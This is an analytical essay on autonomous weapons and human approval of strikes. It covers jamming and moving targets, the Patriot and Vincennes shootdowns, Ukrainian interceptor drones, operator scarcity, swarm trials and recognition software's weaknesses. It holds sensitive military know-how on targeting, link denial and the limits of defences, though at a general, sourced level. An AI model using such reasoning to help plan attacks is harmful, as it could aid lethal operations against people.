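### Targets that move

A bridge or fuel depot will be in the same place when the drone arrives, so a planner can approve the target before launch. If the drone loses its radio link and satellite positioning, it needs autonomous navigation, such as software that compares the ground below with stored pictures, but it doesn't need to select a target. Many long-range attacks work this way. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman told RBC-Ukraine that most Russian missiles and drones follow pre-programmed routes, though operators have steered some of them into moving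 targets.

A truck may drive away after the link fails. If the drone flies at speed v and is a distance d away, the truck has d/v to escape. At speed u, it could then be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (u × d / v)².

Suppose the truck drives at 60 km/h and the drone flies at 150 km/h. If the link fails 1 km from the target, the drone has to search half a square kilometre. If it fails 10 km away, the search area is a hundred times larger, at 50 square kilometres, and contains many more vehicles that the software could mistake for the right one. A relay that maintains the link for a few more kilometres therefore makes the search much easier.

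Finding an approved target again is different from choosing a new one. Anti-ship missiles have found approved targets again for decades. A missile flying at 900 km/h takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 km. In that time a ship at 55 km/h can travel about 6 km, so the missile uses its own radar to find it. The crew chose the ship, though the missile may hit another one if several are close together. Jamming forces an army to let software select targets only if nobody could identify the target before the link failed, or if the target can no longer be told apart from others.

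### How much of the fighting is like that?

No one has published a count of how often this happens, but the war in Ukraine allows a rough estimate for drone attacks. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov puts drones' share of battlefield strikes there above 95 per cent, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

In April 2026, about 68 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones flew without fibre-optic cables. If they lost their radio links in 37 per cent of sorties, as Jakub Jajcay's team did in 2024 and 2025, about 25 in every 100 strike sorties would lose the link. If half of those drones lost it before the pilot had picked a target, software that selected targets could help in about 13 sorties in 100. If only a tenth did, the figure would be between two and three. Both figures would be lower in practice because some of the drones would be heading for a bunker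 or a damaged vehicle whose position the crew already knew.

The estimate combines one team's records with a national average from a later year, and it leaves out attacks that crews never attempt because they expect to lose the link. Since the Starlink block, these include most Russian attacks on moving vehicles far behind the front. Such attacks are few compared with the nearly 180,000 targets Ukraine reported hitting in May alone, but a rocket launcher or a locomotive 50 km behind the front can be worth far more than another truck near it.

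Mobile missile launchers are probably the strongest case for automatic target selection. They come out of hiding, fire and leave, often deep in enemy territory, so a planner may know only the area to search. If a drone circles there for hours without a link, someone must have authorized it beforehand to attack any launcher of a given type, and the drone selects the target itself.

Communication is hardest under water. Sea water absorbs most radio signals, and sound takes ten seconds to travel 15 km, carries little data and can reveal the sender. Submarines can guide torpedoes through a trailing wire, but an uncrewed vessel that waits for weeks far from its base can't stay connected by wire. Submarines have rarely attacked ships since 1945, but underwater combat could be a large part of a war in the Pacific.

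Uncrewed jets sent far ahead of crewed fighters are a less clear case. A pilot can approve an attack on an enemy formation before the jets go in, but not on new aircraft that appear after the link fails. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate how often that would happen.

In a land war like Ukraine's, jamming therefore seems to force weapons to decide for themselves in a few per cent of drone attacks, and in perhaps one in eight at most. The share would probably be higher in a war in the Pacific, where distances are greater and many important targets move.

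### If every link fails

People who expect communications denial to become total can reply that these figures describe a passing stage of the war. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. Russia and Ukraine could run short of fibre, an enemy could shoot down relays or satellites, and crews who transmit reveal where they are. On this view, an army would lose most of its links in the decisive battle. It would need to have autonomous weapons ready beforehand, because it would be too late to start training and testing target-recognition software.

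Autonomous weapons would also give an army a reason to jam more. Today, an army that jams every frequency also grounds its own radio-controlled drones. If its weapons needed no radio link, it could jam every frequency and keep attacking while its opponent's radio-controlled weapons failed. Both sides might then stop leaving any frequencies usable.

This is a serious argument about radio, but total jamming wouldn't affect drones controlled by cable or approvals the crew has already given. It would also disrupt the attacker's own reconnaissance, and an army has to know roughly where the enemy is before it sends autonomous weapons there. Without radio, a supervised force could still pilot drones out to about 50 km and strike fixed targets much further away. It would lose most of its ability to hunt moving targets deep behind the front, while an opponent with good autonomous weapons would keep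 that ability. Russia partly lost it after the Starlink block.

An army could try to avoid that loss by letting a weapon select targets only after its link has failed, within an area and period that a commander has set. The enemy could then end human supervision at any time by jamming the link, and could put out decoys first.

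## When is an attack too fast for a person to approve each shot?

An attack can be over before anyone has time to approve a shot, even with a perfect radio link. Navies and armies faced this problem decades ago when defending ships and bases against missiles, and they adopted weapons that can fire by themselves while a crew watches. Air and missile defence is still the strongest case for giving up approval of each shot. Its combat record includes serious errors by both automated weapons and people.

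### Ships and bases that defend themselves

The US Navy mounts the Phalanx gun on its ships as a last line of defence. It has its own radar and fires up to 75 rounds a second. In automatic mode, it detects objects whose speed and direction make them a threat, tracks them, shoots, and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. The crew decides when to switch this mode on and can stop the gun. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the gun's range of roughly 1,500 metres in five seconds. Nobody can study each missile in that time, but the crew can usually decide well beforehand to switch on automatic mode.

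Aegis, the radar and combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area with long-range missiles. The crew can write rules about speed, height, heading and identity and let the ship fire automatically at anything that matches them, or they can approve each shot themselves.

The Army's Patriot missile system offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, says engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scuds,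 because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control step by step.

### Two wrong shots in 2003

Patriot was used in combat again in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

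One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered types used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado should have answered an automatic "friend or foe" signal, but its equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had poor information about what else was flying.

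They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed. So people made the decision to fire, but they added little to the computer's classification.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they improvised a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, this also released them to fire, and the first available launcher did. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

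The inquiries found many warning signs. The Defense Science Board reported that the friend-or-foe equipment had already done badly in many training exercises, and that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships shared data much less well than people assumed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) adds that earlier tests had revealed problems with classifying aircraft, but that crews were never taught about them in training. The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

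The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better software, displays and training. Hawley agrees crews need more training, but he doubts it can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He also says an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### What speed cost

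Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot wrongly shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Even a very low error rate per flight produces a high share of wrong shots when there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

At the same error rate per flight, days with 100 friendly flights and 200 incoming missiles would average about one wrong shot every 200 days. The real rate would vary with routes, equipment and the number of batteries, but this rough estimate suggests that automatic fire is much easier to justify in a heavy missile attack than in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that Patriot's automatic design would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

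Taking away the crew's authority to fire is also risky. After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force banned Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask. Iraqi ballistic missiles flew for three to seven minutes, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), and Patriot needed part of that time to detect and intercept them. The ban did no visible harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

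A crew could have let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles while approving every shot at anything that might be an aircraft. That would probably have saved the Tornado if the operators had used the minute they had to question the computer, but it wouldn't have saved the F-18, which was shot down because the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist.

### The airliner that was climbing

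Fifteen years before those shootdowns, people with more time and better data made a far deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

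The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting only a civilian identification signal, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Yet a crew member reported that it was descending, and others believed the same. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator also picked up a military signal from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and mistakenly matched it to the airliner. A sailor checked the airline timetable but didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the times involved two time zones.

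Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire at the aircraft. He told his superiors that he intended to, and they told him to warn it first, but they couldn't check his information in time. Two crew members of the USS Sides, another American ship nearby, recalled identifying the plane as an Iranian pilgrim flight and reporting it, but the officer they said they told didn't remember hearing it.

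An automatic Aegis would also have shot down Flight 655 if its rule had been to fire on any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings. It would have used the airliner's correct height and signal, and it wouldn't have been under stress, which investigators blamed for the misreadings, according to Time. But the Department of Defense points out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, doubted that the wrong height report had decided the matter, since the ship still faced an unidentified aircraft that was getting closer and not answering.

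The Vincennes case therefore weakens the assumption that a person with a few more minutes will prevent the kind of error that Patriot made. It doesn't show that software makes fewer such errors, because nobody knows what rules the crew would have given it. A better display might have helped most. Crowe recommended making it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have shown the person deciding the system's accurate data.

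### One click from the operator

Ukraine needs fast defences every night against large numbers of cheap Russian Shahed-type attack drones, and it increasingly uses small interceptor drones to stop them. In combat in 2026, the Ukrainian company MaXon Systems used an interceptor that reportedly automates 95 per cent of the process. DroneXL (2026) dates its first confirmed kills, in the Kharkiv region, to 8 June, though UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* cites a 22 May announcement that it had been used in combat.

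Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the operator chooses the target in the software and makes "one click", according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). DroneXL reports that the operator uses two buttons. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that after the operator has selected a Shahed and ordered the attack, the software guides the drone, recognises the target and strikes. The 95 per cent therefore excludes the decision to attack, which the operator still makes.

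Octopus, a British-Ukrainian interceptor drone, is a less clear case. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief uses it as its example of a weapon that attacks without approval for each interception. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, by the military researcher Jack Watling, mentions only image recognition that guides the drone over the last stretch. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Deploy 8,000 Octopus Interceptor Drones Against Russian Attacks* likewise refers to automatic guidance. A drone with such guidance can still wait for a person to pick the target, so the opinion article is weak evidence that Octopus attacks without approval.

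Another Ukrainian company, SkyFall, is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. An army can automate the launch and still require a person to approve the strike. If a Shahed flying at 185 km/h is 15 km away and an interceptor flies towards it at 280 km/h, they meet in just under two minutes, during which a person can check the target. If that person rejects the strike, the army has wasted at most a $1,000 drone.

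Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that Russia's newer drones can cut the reaction time of Ukrainian gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. That is less than the seven seconds allowed for approval in the earlier time budgets. But Ukraine also has a network of acoustic sensors and spotters that feeds a shared digital map and can detect a drone before the gun crew sees it. If the network tracks a jet drone 50 km away at 500 km/h, someone has six minutes to approve it as a target, which leaves the gun crew's six seconds for shooting.

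### When too many arrive at once

The number of attackers may be harder to handle than their speed. RUSI reports that Ukraine first lost a Patriot system when 75 drones attacked it in succession. The defenders shot down 73, and the other two got through and damaged it.

If 75 drones arrived four seconds apart and one person took seven seconds to approve each shot, that person would approve the last shot almost four minutes after its target appeared. A Shahed would fly nearly 12 km in that time. Two people sharing the work would keep up. One person could also approve firing on the whole raid at once, provided no friendly aircraft were in the area.

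DroneXL raises the question of what will happen to human approval on a night with 2,000 drones. At seven seconds per drone, approving every shot would take just under four hours in total, or about 12 minutes each for 20 operators in different parts of the country. That total is manageable, but a hundred drones may converge on one city within minutes. An air force could keep human approval for most of the night and switch to supervised automatic fire over that city during the peak, after clearing its own aircraft away.

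### Do automated interceptors hit more often?

The many figures for interceptor drones don't show whether automation raises the success rate. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the success rate of interceptor missions above 60 per cent, and UNITED24 Media quotes President Zelenskyy as giving an average of 68 per cent. Pilots probably flew most of these missions, since SkyFall counts only dozens of AI-assisted strikes among thousands of interceptions. One crew told UNITED24 Media that its piloted drones succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Janes reports that the manufacturer of Skyhammer, a British jet-powered interceptor that guides itself using tracks from a command system, claims a success rate of 70 per cent.

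| Interceptor | Guidance near the target | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptors in general | Probably pilots in most cases | Over 60%, or 68% |
| One experienced crew | Pilot | About 95% |
| Skyhammer | Software | 70%, from the manufacturer |
| SkyFall's AI-assisted drones | Software | Dozens of hits, number of launches unknown |
| MaXon | Software | No published rate |

The difference between 68 and 70 per cent is not meaningful here, because the targets, weather and counting methods may all differ. Two other widely quoted figures give interceptors' share of the drones destroyed, not the chance that an interceptor hits. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) puts their share of all the drones Ukraine destroyed at about 30 per cent by late winter, and C4ISRNET (2026) reports a share of over 70 per cent for Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in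 February. A third figure, the 84 per cent of jet-powered Shaheds in *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), includes drones that other weapons shot down and ones that crews jammed.

Waiting for approval might do more harm by leaving the defenders no time for a second attempt. If each interceptor succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, two attempts stop 84 per cent of drones. One attempt stops only 60 per cent, and that drop is larger than the gap between most of the rates in the table. But if the interceptor is slow, there may be no time for a second attempt even with instant approval. Watling warns that jet-powered drones may pass before interceptors can climb high enough, in which case a faster interceptor or an earlier launch would help more than removing the approval step.

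Interception also depends on the communications link. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in October that satellite outages put the recent gains at risk. MaXon's interceptor should be less exposed to outages because its operator clicks early, just as early approval makes attack drones less exposed.

### An hour for permission

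The longest delays on record come mainly from the approval process, not the operator's reaction time. In November 2025 the US Army's 25th Infantry Division spent two weeks in Hawaii practising to defend and retake islands. Defense One's original report on the exercise, *How the Army's most tech-forward units are practicing for war* (2025), says that new equipment sent targeting information faster, but approval to fire still took around an hour in some cases. It attributes this to a "reluctance to assume risk on fires", meaning artillery and other long-range attacks. General James Mingus, then the Army's second most senior officer, said the Army had introduced new technology without updating the process around it.

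Defense One doesn't say how many requests took an hour or what worried the commanders, so the hour is a single example and can't be treated as an average. Some of that time may have gone to checking for friendly troops. Still, an hour is more than 500 times as long as a seven-second approval. An enemy mortar crew that moves every ten minutes is safe from an army that takes an hour to approve a shot. Cutting the wait to five minutes would put the crew in danger, even if a person still approved each shot.

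Fully autonomous weapons wouldn't necessarily eliminate the hour's delay. Someone still has to decide to launch them, and a commander who hesitates to approve a single shell may take even longer to approve a weapon that chooses its own target. The Army could save most of the time by letting junior officers approve attacks within agreed limits, with a person still deciding on each target.

Legal disputes can delay a defence even longer. RUSI reports that factories were available to build Octopus from February 2025, but disputes over intellectual property delayed production until the autumn, after a summer of severe Russian drone attacks.

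### Attacks that are as fast as defence

Missile defence is unusual because the attacker chooses the moment, the target is visible only briefly, and failing to shoot may be fatal. In most offensive missions, the army can choose when to begin. The times in this table are rough estimates for typical cases.

| Mission | Time in which a shot is useful | When a person could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rocket from a nearby launcher | Under a second to a few seconds | Only beforehand, by switching on automatic fire |
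| Shooting at an armed vehicle met at close range | Seconds | Beforehand, if reconnaissance has found it |
| Hitting an air-defence radar that switches on briefly | Seconds to minutes | Beforehand for a known radar, otherwise at once |
| Hitting a launcher that has just fired | Minutes | While the weapon is on its way |
| Attacking a truck on a road | Minutes | While the drone approaches |
| Destroying a bridge or depot | Days or longer | Before launch |

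Close encounters and radars that switch on only briefly come nearest to missile defence in how little time they leave a person to approve a shot. A ground robot that turns a corner and meets an enemy tank has no time to send a picture and wait for an answer. Its commander could allow it beforehand to return fire, or to attack any armoured vehicle within a small area for the next few minutes, but then the software selects the target. Identifying an enemy is harder for this software than for Phalanx, because the speed and direction of a missile flying straight at a ship show that it is attacking, while a tank around the corner may belong to the robot's own side.

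## Does autonomy win by letting fewer people field more weapons?

Even with enough time to approve attacks, an army may have too few people to do it. Trained drone operators are scarce in Ukraine, and each army targets the other's. If every attack drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits how many drones an army can send at once. An enemy whose drones need no pilots could send more, and might win even if each of its drones were worse. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with twice as many weapons wins if each is more than a quarter as effective as an enemy weapon.

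That supports full autonomy only if an army has more drones than its operators can supervise. Suppose two armies each have 300 drones ready for an attack, but one has 60 operators and the other has 300.

| Drones per operator | Drones the smaller army can send | Drones the larger army can send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 |
| 3 | 180 | 300 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 |
| No operators needed | 300 | 300 |

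The smaller army has five drones for each operator, so full autonomy would let it send five times as many drones as one-to-one piloting does. But if each operator can supervise five drones, the army can already send all of them, and full autonomy would not increase the number.

### How scarce are operators?

Ukraine is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that front-line units often have 50 to 60 per cent of the people they are supposed to have, and some have only 30 per cent. About 200,000 troops are absent without leave, and analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000. In some sectors, no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 km of front.

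These figures cover the whole army, so they don't show how many drones stay on the ground for lack of a pilot. That number would settle whether operators are the bottleneck, but no published count has turned up. Some units seem to be short of drones instead. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that pilots often would rather buy another drone than an expensive upgrade for one they have. They would have little reason to if they had more drones than they could fly.

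Replacing infantry with robots can increase the demand for operators. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely, according to CSIS.

Russia has made the shortage worse by hunting drone crews. Its elite drone unit, Rubicon, has about 5,000 members and finds operators by intercepting their signals, according to Forces News. An analyst cited by RFE/RL said one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. A battalion commander told CNN that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week, ABC 17 News reports. These are probably among the worst cases, and the 70 per cent figure is third-hand. Still, a unit with such losses can't fly many drones that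 need a pilot, however many it has.

A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) says that pilots are much harder to replace than drones. Automation can cut pilot training from about five weeks to a day or less, but a person still has to choose the target for these drones, so a supervised force can also benefit from the shorter training. A day is unlikely to be enough for new operators to also learn how to set up their equipment and stay hidden.

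### Getting operators out of range

As Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The Cipher Brief reports that the near-term goal was to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate goal was full autonomy. Fedorov lost the post in July 2026, according to B.T.'s *Ukraine får ny forsvarsminister* (2026), so the ministry's priorities may have changed.

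The near-term goal would already protect most operators. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* describes a "kill zone" that now extends up to 25 km from the front. An operator in Kyiv is far outside it and can still approve every attack. Full autonomy wouldn't get everyone else out of the kill zone, because someone has to bring short-range drones near the front and launch them. It would leave fewer radio signals for Rubicon to trace, but fibre-optic cables also do that.

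Having each operator supervise several drones also reduces the number of people at risk. An army that wants 100 drones in the air needs 100 operators if each flies one, but only 34 if each supervises three. That gives Rubicon about a third as many people to find. But each operator lost grounds three drones instead of one, so an army that loses 70 per cent of its operators still loses the use of about 70 per cent of its drones.

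Rubicon's success does not clearly support the claim that human-supervised forces lose. Ukrainian crews have suffered some of their worst losses against the unit, but it also relies on human operators, including pilots for its fibre-optic drones.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-documented field trials of one person supervising a swarm were part of OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested small drones and ground robots in mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots searched buildings, gathered clues and used Bluetooth to "neutralise" mock enemies. A commander in a virtual-reality headset chose a task, such as surveying a building. Software could then pick suitable robots, which planned their own routes.

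The team used up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots in the exercise, but one commander didn't have all of them moving at once. On the day important visitors watched, the commander had 91 real vehicles ready and sent out 74 in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the number used during the shift reached 103. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so fewer were in the air at any one time. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, but they were all simulated.

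The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and voice. About 3 per cent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) crossed the threshold for overload. The share rose to 16 per cent while the visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles busy as possible. The longest unbroken overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the commander struggled with network and software faults. A person who needs 20 seconds to check a target could have checked about a dozen in that time.

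The true workload may have been higher. Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a main part of the job, but the eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so they estimated visual workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the computer that passed on orders, so the swarm took far more than one person to run.

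The targets are OFFSET's biggest limitation as evidence in the dispute about approving attacks, because the organisers represented civilians, enemies and bombs with printed tags, which work much like barcodes. Once a robot had read a tag, the software looked up what it stood for and started any response needed, so the commander didn't have to decide whether a dark shape under a tree was a tank or a tractor. OFFSET therefore shows that one trained person can direct dozens of real robots, but not how many attacks that person could properly check.

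It does suggest that having to direct vehicles closely uses up a commander's attention. One of the two commanders reported feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to keep giving explicit orders. At one point this commander had to pick out simulated drones one by one, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Checking individual targets for friendly soldiers might be similarly tiring.

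Some limits would have remained even without a human commander. In the DARPA OFFSET CCAST swarm, crowding blocked vehicles from carrying out their tasks (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*).

### Small swarms at the front

Ukraine uses much smaller groups of drones in combat. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2025, describes attacks with Swarmer's drone-coordination software. One officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Other units had used it with up to eight, and Swarmer had tested it with 25.

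In a common attack, a reconnaissance drone and two bombers target a Russian trench. The mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator), and the officer says it would take nine without the software. That is still one person for every drone. If the same three people can run eight drones, each person handles about 2.7. But the software makes each drone more expensive, and at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

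The operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to attack when they spot an enemy position. The drones then decide which of them drops its bombs, and when. Swarmer says that a human makes the decision to attack, but To Vima doesn't make clear whether the operator sees the position before giving the command. If not, nobody has approved the target. The same three people could run the mission whether or not the operator sees the position first.

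Ukraine also uses group control to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones take off one after another, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes, switching between them with one click. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator handled or whether the battalion also received more drones.

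Attack drones could arrive one at a time in the same way. If each needs a person for the last three minutes and they arrive three minutes apart, one operator can handle 20 an hour and look at every target. But if the drones have to arrive together to overwhelm a defence, the operator has to approve several attacks at once or have more people to help.

Euromaidan Press reports that pilots struggle with more than about five drones at a time, while AI might be able to control hundreds. It also contrasts 700 autonomous interceptors with 700 human pilots, but leaves out human-supervised interceptors. If each person could supervise ten interceptors, 700 of them would need 70 people, so supervision alone would cut the number of people needed by 90 per cent.

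### Approving a group or an area

An army can send many weapons per person against fixed targets without letting software choose any targets. Russia launches hundreds of Shahed-type drones in a single attack. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls this a salvo, not a swarm, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and no public evidence shows that they redistribute targets among themselves.

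Approving targets as a group can also work when they are moving. If a reconnaissance drone finds ten armoured vehicles in one column, a person might need a minute to study the column, but more than three minutes to approve each vehicle separately at 20 seconds apiece. Once the person approves the column, the drones can divide up the vehicles. The person has still looked at everything the drones may attack, so little human control is lost as long as the software can keep track of the column.

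An area is riskier to approve because new people and vehicles can enter it. The expected number of wrong attacks on these newcomers is roughly

newcomers per hour × hours × chance that the software attacks one by mistake.

Suppose six friendly or civilian vehicles enter the area every hour and the software would attack one in ten of them. An approval that lasts ten minutes leads to 0.1 wrong attacks on average, while one that lasts three hours leads to 1.8. The person gave the same approval in both cases but couldn't have judged vehicles that hadn't arrived yet. A commander can keep the risk low by choosing a small area and a short period, or an area that civilians and friendly forces can't reach.

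Approving targets one by one can also become a formality if there are too many of them. The Cipher Brief advises armies to treat such overload as a design constraint, not a staffing problem. But staffing could help a lot with Ukraine's Avengers program, which makes at most 12,000 finds a week. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take 67 hours, less than two people's working week. At five minutes each, 25 people working 40 hours a week could check them all. The main danger is that hundreds of finds arrive in the same hour, or that the people checking them also have other urgent work.

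During exercises, an army could slip known wrong targets into the queue to find how many drones an operator can supervise before approval becomes a formality. If operators reject nine out of ten of these targets when they supervise three drones, but only three out of ten when they supervise twelve, their judgement has lost most of its value at twelve. Neither the OFFSET trials nor the reports on Swarmer include such a test.

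### How many of the drones use AI?

AI drones do not yet appear to be doing much of the fighting, which suggests that autonomy has not won through greater numbers. Ukraine's first 10,000 drones with AI guidance equalled only about 0.5 per cent of the drones it built in 2024. The share has probably grown since, as the 50,000 Skynode S drones alone would equal 2.5 per cent of the 2024 total, but no published figure for 2026 was found. The share of drones that choose their own targets must be much smaller.

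Drones, most of them piloted or supervised by people, already destroy the great majority of targets in Ukraine. A shortage of operators hasn't prevented human-controlled drones from dominating the battlefield, though this doesn't show that autonomous drones would do worse.

Armies have also fielded more drones by adding crews. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) reports that one Russian group of forces commanded about 1,700 drone crews by the autumn. At three to six people per crew, that is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people. Russia can staff crews more easily because it has more soldiers, so labour-saving software is more useful to Ukraine.

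Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that by 2027 people will be fully or partly removed from decisions to attack. Militarnyi wrote in August 2026 that neither side had autonomous swarms at scale. Ukraine had drones that coordinated in small groups, and Russia had large numbers of drones that didn't coordinate.

### How long would a lead last?

An army that fields a better weapon first has an advantage only until the enemy copies or counters the weapon. If the weapon brings 20 per cent more hits for three weeks, it adds only about 1 per cent to the year's total. A short lead can still matter if the army uses it in a decisive battle.

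The hunt for operators shows how armies copy each other. Bob Tollast, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), says that Ukraine's small drone units were highly effective until Russia made a huge effort to learn from them. Rubicon also spreads what it learns. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), it trains crews from regular units, gets equipment directly from manufacturers and tells them what to improve.

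Rubicon began its systematic attacks on Ukrainian drone operators in February 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine must build “anti-Rubicon” hunter units to target elite Russian drone crews* reports that the military expert Mariia Berlinska called for Ukraine to respond with hunter units that would copy the Russian tactics. A year after the attacks began, Ukraine was reporting thousands of hits a month on Russian operator positions. In *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. In Vivaldi, it became the target* (Zoria, 2026), a Ukrainian general says that his corps used drones without limit on every Rubicon position it found and that Rubicon's morale fell sharply. The general has an interest in saying so, but both sides are now clearly hunting each other's operators. *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that one of the four posts belonged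 to Rubicon.

An army can also lose a lead through its own mistakes. The first large-scale use of AI-guided drones was in Ukraine in March 2024, according to the head of the drone company Twist Robotics, but soldiers had lost interest by June. Another company had sold cheap kits without training, and units that set them up badly concluded that AI guidance didn't work. Russia meanwhile got better results from drones controlled through fibre-optic cables.

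Autonomous software might give an army a longer lead than most inventions do. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much slower to copy. An enemy may still be able to counter the software without copying it. For example, Russia could make its drones swerve away from an AI interceptor trained on their usual flight patterns, and the interceptor's makers would then need new data to retrain it.

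Ukraine could benefit from needing fewer operators even if Russia caught up the next day, as the smaller army benefited in the example with 300 drones on each side.

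## How easily are autonomous weapons fooled?

An enemy can take away an autonomous weapon's advantage by tricking it into attacking the wrong target or overlooking a real one. If such tricks are easy, a force that keeps people in control may gain more from the mistakes they prevent than it loses by waiting for their decisions.

### Learning from examples

Developers train recognition software on many pictures that people have labelled, for example as "tank" or "truck". The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It may use any pattern that separates the pictures, including the background. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand on sand, the program may rely partly on the sand and do worse on the same tanks in a forest. Researchers call this change between training and use distributional shift. In earlier tests, the Pentagon's Maven software identified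 objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for Army analysts. Its training data was weighted towards deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

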